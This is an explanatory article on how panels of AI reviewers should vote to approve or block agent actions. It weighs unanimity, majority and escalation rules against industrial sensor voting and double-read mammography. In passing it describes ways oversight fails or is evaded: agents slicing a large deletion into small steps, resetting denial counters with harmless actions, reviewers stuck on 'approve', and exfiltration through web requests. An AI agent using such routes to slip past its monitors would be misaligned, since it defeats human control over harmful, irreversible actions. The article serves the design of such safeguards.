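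Switching off even a small share of reviews can cancel the benefit of a strict rule. In the running example, if false blocks led users to turn off the unanimous panel for just 2.7% of harmful actions, as many harmful actions would get through as with a majority panel that stayed on throughout. Administrators can set a company-wide default mode in Claude Code, but that alone doesn't stop users from switching to another.

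Sending every block to a person creates a different problem, because people stop checking carefully. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. A person reviewing a unanimous panel's blocks would see 14 false alarms for each correct one, and might well approve the dangerous action out of habit. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) includes this fatigue in a model of escalation, where a person's chance of missing a dangerous action depends on their workload at the time.

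The number of false blocks also depends on how many actions the panel reviews. In OpenAI's sample, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. If a unanimous panel reviewed only the same 7.2% of the running example's actions, it would stop about 10 harmless ones instead of 141, or somewhat more if the reviewed actions were harder to judge. But the exempt actions have to be safe. In Ji and colleagues' test, 36.8% of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which Claude Code doesn't check. Including those edits raised the share of harmful actions that went through from 70.3% to 81%.

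## Which rule suits irreversible actions, and which suits routine ones?

An action is irreversible if a false approval destroys something that nobody can restore, while a false block only delays the action. If the panel wrongly approves the database deletion, the records are gone, but if it wrongly blocks the deletion, the agent can try again tomorrow. Irreversibility therefore tends to raise the harm of a false approval relative to that of a false block, and this ratio determines the best rule. Waiting can also do harm, for example when an agent is trying to shut out an intruder, and this lowers the ratio.

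An action's severity doesn't depend only on whether it is reversible. Permanently deleting a scratch file does little harm, but a wrong charge can make a customer miss a rent payment even if the company later refunds it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions by how reversible they are and treats severity separately.

### Four actions on the running example's scale

The next table applies the three rules to four kinds of action, assuming that 1% of each kind is harmful. Losses are in false blocks per 1,000 actions. The last column gives the policy with the lowest loss, and that loss, if the three reviewers cast one shared vote 40% of the time.

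| Action | Cost ratio | Any-approver rule | Majority rule | Unanimity rule | Cheapest if reviewers share votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatting a file | 1 | 2.8 | 7.5 | 141 | approve without review (10) |
| Sending a routine email | 50 | 136 | 21 | 142 | majority (53) |
| Deleting data with no backup | 1,000 | 2,710 | 287 | 151 | unanimity (511) |
| Destroying the only key to an encrypted archive | 10,000 | 27,100 | 2,807 | 241 | block everything (990) |

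With independent reviewers, the any-approver rule suits the file, the majority rule suits the email and the unanimity rule suits the other two. Shared mistakes change the choice for the file and the key. Reviewing the reformatted file is no longer worthwhile, because blocking good edits would lose more than blocking bad ones would save. Three approvals are no longer enough to justify destroying the key. When reviewers share votes this often, three approvals justify acting only up to a cost ratio of about 2,180, as calculated earlier, and at the key's ratio of 10,000 the unanimity rule would lose 4,165.

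More reviewers of the same kind wouldn't fix the decision about the key. The panel needs evidence that could be right when all three reviewers are wrong, such as a trial run on a copy or information from someone who knows what the archive holds. Adding one check that is as accurate as a reviewer but errs independently would cut the loss from 4,165 to 555, well below the loss from blocking everything. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends the same principle for agents in general: the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should get before it runs.

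Making an action reversible is often easier than reviewing it more strictly. If the agent makes a working copy of the data before deleting it, a false approval wastes only the time needed to restore the data, and the majority rule may be strict enough. Waghmare and Sufi call an action fully restorable only if someone has saved the earlier state in full, the agent can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A message to a customer doesn't meet the last condition, even if the agent can delete it from the server.

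Restoring a saved copy can also do damage. In one experiment, a second person edited a file after the agent had changed it, and restoring the original from the saved copy erased that person's work every time. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line.

### How sensors vote in emergency shutdown systems

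Designers of chemical plants and oil platforms faced the same choice of rule long before designers of AI panels did. Sensors measure the pressure or temperature, and a voting rule determines whether the plant shuts down. A dangerous failure, which leaves the plant running when it should stop, is like a false approval, and a needless shutdown is like a false block.

Engineers count votes to *stop*, so "one-of-two" means that either of two sensors can shut the plant down. This matches the unanimity rule with two reviewers, where either can block an action. "Two-of-two" means that both sensors must signal a shutdown, which matches the any-approver rule, where one approval is enough to proceed. "Two-of-three" is the majority rule.

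Let $f$ be the probability that one sensor fails to respond when the plant needs it, and $s$ the rate at which one sensor causes needless shutdowns. Let $\beta$ be the share of failures that hit all the sensors at once, for instance because the same technician miscalibrated them. For hidden failures, the general formulas of Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, then reduce to these:

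| Sensor vote | Approval rule | Failure when needed | Needless shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-of-two | Unanimity, 2 reviewers | $\tfrac43(1-\beta)^2f^2+\beta f$ | $2s$ |
| Two-of-two | Any-approver, 2 reviewers | $2f$ | about $\beta s$ |
| Two-of-three | Majority, 3 reviewers | $4(1-\beta)^2f^2+\beta f$ | about $\beta s$ |

The top row has a factor of 4/3, rather than just the $f^2$ expected for two independent sensors, because a hidden failure lasts until the next inspection. Each sensor is therefore more likely to be broken late in the interval than early, and both are most likely to be broken at the same time just before the inspection. KIVI's *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (2025) uses nearly the same expressions. The fuller formulas of IEC 61508, the international standard for such systems, also cover failures that a sensor's own diagnostics catch, as *SIL Calculations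 and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) explains.

*Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), by the engineering consultancy Kenexis, works through an example in which a single sensor fails 3.3% of the time and failures have no common cause. The table also shows the results of the formulas when 15% of failures have a common cause. It gives needless shutdowns as multiples of the rate for one sensor.

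| | Failure when needed, no common cause | Failure when needed, 15% common | Needless shutdowns, no common cause | Needless shutdowns, 15% common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 3.3% | 3.3% | 1 | 1 |
| One-of-two | 0.14% | 0.60% | 2 | 2 |
| Two-of-two | 6.6% | 6.6% | 0.0006 | 0.15 |
| Two-of-three | 0.43% | 0.81% | 0.002 | 0.15 |

Two-of-three voting improves on a single sensor in both respects, and no single faulty sensor can stop the plant or keep it running through an emergency. Kenexis attributes its popularity to plants that need high safety but can't tolerate frequent needless shutdowns. *Explained*, by the speed-monitoring equipment maker Istec, reports that the American Petroleum Institute's standard 670 requires two-of-three voting to protect highly critical machinery from overspeed. According to *Reactor Protection System of PWR Design Analysis*, nuclear reactor shutdown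 systems usually need two votes out of three or two out of four.

Needless shutdowns are a safety problem as well as an expense. Ye points out that they make operators distrust the system and bypass it, and that each restart is another chance for human error. Users bypass an agent's safeguards in much the same way when they switch off its permission checks after too many prompts.

The 15% comes from Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), who reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They recommend assuming a 15% common share for pressure, level, temperature and flow sensors, where the industry's handbook had assumed 6%, and 20% instead of 5% for fire dampers. Some installations had no common failures of a given type and others had many, so an average can be far off for any one installation.

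For rare failures, $\beta$ nearly equals the correlation between two sensors' errors. Studies of AI judges have found correlations of 0.33 to 0.56, which puts AI reviewers in a much worse position than sensors. AI reviewers are also individually less accurate. A majority of three sensors misses less than 1% of emergencies in this example, but a majority of the running example's reviewers misses 2.8% of harmful actions, or 5.7% if they share votes. The popularity of two-of-three voting is therefore good evidence that majority rule balances the two errors well, but it is poor evidence that the rule is safe enough for an AI panel protecting something irreplaceable.

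Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), ties the number of safeguards to the reliability required for a hazard. Under ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), one good channel should be enough for less serious faults if the plant can accept a failure rate of 1 in 100 or worse. For rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, inspectors should look for at least two redundant means of protection, and the operator has to show that common causes contribute little. A unanimous panel whose reviewers share votes 40% of the time misses about 1 harmful action in 25, so it wouldn't count as one good channel, let alone three, where the target is 1 in 100.

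### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast screening is closer to AI review because its reviewers interpret evidence instead of measuring a pressure. In many European programmes, two specialists read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. A recall corresponds to an objection. If either reader can order one, the rule is unanimity, because both readers must clear the woman. Other programmes escalate disagreements to a third reader or to a discussion.

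Recalling a woman whenever either reader asks finds more cancers but causes more false alarms than relying on the first reader alone. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covered 99,013 screenings, adding the second reader's recalls raised the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6% and cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screenings, or 82 more cancers and 530 more false alarms. Letting the second reader recall women is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and few people would dispute that it is.

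Arbitration removes many of those false alarms. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) examined records of 805,206 women in England. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of them, and recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised that to 6.19%. After arbitration, 4.08% were recalled. Of the 7,055 cancers, 627 were spotted only by the second reader.

Reviews that pool several studies agree that double reading detects more cancers but disagree about its effect on recalls. The evidence tables in the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) include three studies in which double reading with consensus or arbitration detected 4.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 4.2 for a single reader. False alarms in those studies were almost equal, at 46.1 and 47.0 per 1,000 respectively. Across four studies, including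 two of those three, double reading raised recalls by 8%, with a margin of error that just includes no change. Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, found that arbitration lowers recalls by 4% to 8% and raises detection by 2% to 15%.

The studies behind these averages differ in how they resolve disagreements and in how experienced the readers are. In an earlier review, *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of double reading of mammograms in breast cancer screening*, Dinnes, Moss and colleagues found that double reading detected 3 to 11 more cancers per 10,000 women, and concluded that its effect on recalls depends on the recall policy. The most cautious interpretation is that escalating disagreements keeps most of the benefit of a second reader while adding few or no false alarms.

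Only one of these studies, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), compares the two policies directly. It followed 106,093 screenings in the Netherlands.

| | Women referred | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,315 | 492 |
| Two radiologists, discussing disagreements | 1,448 | 528 |
| Two radiologists, referring if either asks | 1,473 | 530 |

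Discussion avoided 23 false alarms but missed two cancers, so it was the better policy only if a missed cancer is less than about 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Two cancers are far too few to estimate that threshold reliably. The policies also differed less than their names suggest, because a radiologist could still insist on a referral after the discussion, and the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion.

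Arbitration can dismiss a correct objection. Breast-screening detection figures don't show these errors, because women whom the arbiter clears have no further tests. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites two studies in which cancer appeared between screenings more often among women dismissed after a discussion than among women whom both readers had cleared. Even after arbitration, approval following a split vote is weaker evidence of safety than unanimous approval.

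Escalation also depends on readers disagreeing openly. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted a recall, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the software hid the first opinion and 33.0% of the time if it didn't. Some doubtful cases therefore never reached arbitration. Clinics chose whether to hide opinions, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. But the gap fits what experiments have found when AI reviewers see each other's votes.

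### Sending split votes to a person

A panel of three AI reviewers can follow the screening clinics by approving an action if all three approve, blocking it if all three block, and escalating every split to a person. If that person always decided correctly, the panel would let through only 0.1% of harmful actions, as under unanimity, and stop only 0.0125% of harmless ones, as under the any-approver rule. Coughlan's argument about mistrials suggests that reviewers would also have less reason to suppress a doubt.

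The drawback is the workload. In the running example, the reviewers split on 14.25% of harmless actions and 27% of harmful ones. That makes 144 escalations per 1,000 actions, fewer than three of them for harmful actions. At two minutes each, they would take a person nearly five hours. English screening clinics handle about 35 disagreements per 1,000 women. More reviewers mean more splits. In *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, four separate readings of each woman's images led to at least one objection in 15.6% of cases, and the readers then dismissed three quarters of those.

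A panel of more accurate reviewers would escalate far fewer actions. In Anthropic's measurements, Claude Code's two-pass check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and approved 17% of harmful ones. Three independent reviewers with those error rates would escalate about 16 actions per 1,000.

The more serious question is whether the person catches the harm. If the person wrongly approves a share $m$ of the harmful actions that reach them, the overall false approval rate is

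$$0.1\% + 27\%\times m.$$

At $m$ = 10%, this equals 2.8%, the same as for majority rule with no person involved. Anthropic's testers did far worse, approving 83% to 95% of clearly dangerous commands. With people like them, the panel would let through 22% to 26% of harmful actions. If the person approved everything, it would let through 27.1%, the same as the any-approver rule, which is the most lenient.

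Those testers saw a bare prompt. People who also see a reviewer's reason, such as "reviewer C found current customers among these records", might do much better, but no study covered here has measured this. Until one does, a company should keep escalations rare enough to get real attention, which it can do by escalating split verdicts only for irreversible actions. If one action in ten is irreversible, escalations fall from 144 per 1,000 to about 14, and majority rule can settle the other splits.

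Passing the split to another AI model is much cheaper but adds less than it seems to. If an equally good third reviewer settles disagreements between the first two, the result is majority rule, with its 2.8% false approval rate. To improve on that, the arbiter has to know more than the first two or be able to run a test that they can't.

### Majority rule with a veto for one specialist

A company can also let the majority decide but give one reviewer the power to block an action alone. This makes most sense for a reviewer whose mistakes differ from the other reviewers', such as a fixed set of rules or a program that tests the command on a copy.

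Here a specialist joins the three reviewers from the running example, who cast one shared vote 40% of the time. The specialist has the same error rates as the others, but its errors are independent of theirs. The table compares a rule requiring approval from both the specialist and a majority of the three with two panels that require unanimity. Loss is measured in false blocks per 1,000 actions, at a cost ratio of 1,000.

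| | False approvals | False blocks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three reviewers, no specialist | 4.1% | 10.6% | 511 |
| Majority of the three, plus the specialist | 0.57% | 7.3% | 129 |
| All three, plus the specialist | 0.41% | 15.0% | 189 |

Majority rule with the veto makes fewer errors of both kinds than unanimity among the original three. It also beats unanimity among all four up to a cost ratio of about 4,700, because extending the veto to three reviewers who often give the same verdict prevents little extra harm and doubles the false blocks. The customer database, at 5,000, is just above that ratio, and destroying the archive's key is well above it.

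The benefit of a veto depends on which reviewer holds it. In the access requests that Jing and colleagues studied, giving the best model a veto stopped nearly all of the weakest model's wrong approvals. Giving the weakest model a veto over the best could have stopped at most one wrong approval, because the best model made only one.

### Someone has to sort the actions

Using a different rule for each class of action requires a way to decide which class an action belongs to. Waghmare and Sufi define five classes. The agent may act on its own when an action has no effect, and it may carry out restorable actions and then report them. Actions that someone can make good at a known cost need approval or a budget, and those that are hard to recover from need approval each time. The agent should never take irreversible actions alone.

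In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for agents that browse the web, developers label actions in advance as never, always or possibly irreversible. Scrolling is never irreversible, so it runs at once. Uploading a file always is, so a person must approve it. Clicking a button may be, so a language model decides whether to ask the person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by possible damage as well as reversibility, and warns that broad categories block safe actions while very narrow ones are hard to maintain.

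Mistakes in sorting are probably common. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can call, then compared 481 of the labels with classes derived from the tool makers' descriptions and found 118 disagreements. Under the classes from the makers' descriptions, 20 of the 150 tools that needed approval according to the labels would have run without it (13%), and 41 of the 331 that didn't need approval would have required it (12%). Sufi also rechecked 148 of the labels with suggestions from an AI assistant and changed 73, 67 of them to a stricter class. Neither comparison gives a true error rate, because the correct classes aren't known.

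To see how much such mistakes would matter, suppose that in the running example, 900 of every 1,000 actions are emails with a cost ratio of 50 and 100 are deletions. A company can use one rule for everything, or majority for emails and unanimity for deletions.

| Loss per 1,000 actions | Deletions at a ratio of 1,000 | Deletions at a ratio of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for everything | 48 | 160 |
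| Unanimity for everything | 143 | 147 |
| One rule per class, perfect sorting | 34 | 38 |
| One rule per class, 12–13% sorted wrongly | 49 | 68 |

At a ratio of 1,000, sorting errors of this size cancel the benefit, mostly because unanimity blocks so many of the misclassified emails. At 5,000, the company still saves more than half. Separate rules are therefore worth using when the stakes differ enormously, but a factor of 20 hardly justifies them.

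When the sorter is unsure, the stricter class is usually the better guess. At a ratio of 5,000, treating a deletion as an email does as much harm on average as 1.2 false blocks, ten times the harm of treating an email as a deletion. At a ratio of 1,000, the two mistakes are about equally harmful. Waghmare and Sufi put any tool they don't recognise in the irreversible class.

Labeling each tool as reversible or irreversible can't be fully reliable, because whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances. In tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Undoing a commit, a saved set of changes in the version-control program Git, ordinarily worked but lost information if a merge was in progress. Sorting actions by reversibility therefore requires a review of the particular action and the state of the system,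 and that review can also be wrong.

### When one reviewer fails

If a bad update or a broken prompt makes one reviewer block everything, a panel that requires unanimity can't approve any action. Under majority rule, most harmless actions would still go ahead, just as two-of-three voting keeps a plant running when one faulty sensor signals a shutdown. Requiring unanimity only for irreversible actions therefore limits how much one faulty reviewer can block. In the mix of 900 emails and 100 deletions, it would block all the deletions but only about 96 of the emails, and the rest could go ahead while someone fixed the fault.

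A reviewer stuck on "block" is also easy to notice. Kenexis calls failures that cause a needless shutdown *overt*, because the shutdown reveals them, and dangerous failures *covert*, because nothing happens until the emergency. A working reviewer in the running example blocks about 6% of actions, so it would block three unrelated actions in a row only about once in 5,000 tries. It approves the other 94%, so it has about a 5% chance of approving 50 unrelated actions in a row, and a reviewer stuck on "approve" could go unnoticed for a long time.

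Industrial plants find covert sensor failures by testing the sensors at regular intervals. A company can test its AI reviewers the same way by slipping known harmful commands into the queue, with their execution disabled, and checking that each reviewer objects.

### When small actions add up

A panel that judges each deletion separately under a lenient rule might let an agent delete a whole database one old record at a time, because each deletion carries only a small risk. ONR warns its inspectors about the same practice in safety cases, where an operator divides one substantial risk into many parts until each looks negligible. ONR calls this "salami slicing", and its remedy is to add up the parts before deciding how much protection the plant needs.

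Adding up the losses across a batch changes the cost ratio because the loss from wrong deletions grows faster than the loss from delay. Wrongly deleting 500 records does about 500 times as much harm as wrongly deleting one, but holding up the whole batch for an hour does little more harm than holding up a single record. If each deletion has a cost ratio of 10, the batch's ratio may be close to 5,000. The panel should therefore see the agent's whole plan where there is one, because majority rule suits a single deletion but unanimity suits the batch.

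Agents don't always have a plan to show. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), written about military agents, proposes an *irreversibility budget* for this. Each action $a$ gets a score $\iota(a)$ between 0 for fully reversible and 1 for fully irreversible, and the system keeps a running total:

$$I(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\iota(a_j).$$

When the total reaches a set limit, the agent must stop until a person authorises it to continue. If deleting one record scores 0.01 and the limit is 1, the agent must stop after 100 deletions. An agent can't lower the total by mixing in harmless actions, though it could reset a count of consecutive denials that way. The scores and the limit are still matters of judgment, and mistakes in sorting affect them too.

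A running total also misses actions that are harmless separately but harmful together, such as reading a customer list and then opening an outside web page whose address contains the names. To handle this, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any action that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read something, unless the destination is on an approved list.

This rule was tested on recordings of 2,158 agent runs. In 29 of them, an attack had succeeded and the action responsible could be identified. Requiring approval for every action that changed something would have paused 18 of those 29 actions, while the rule that tracks earlier reading would have paused all 29. It would have added only nine approval requests to the 1,895 in the 1,209 runs without an attack. All 11 additional pauses came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. A replay can't show whether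 the person asked for approval would have refused.
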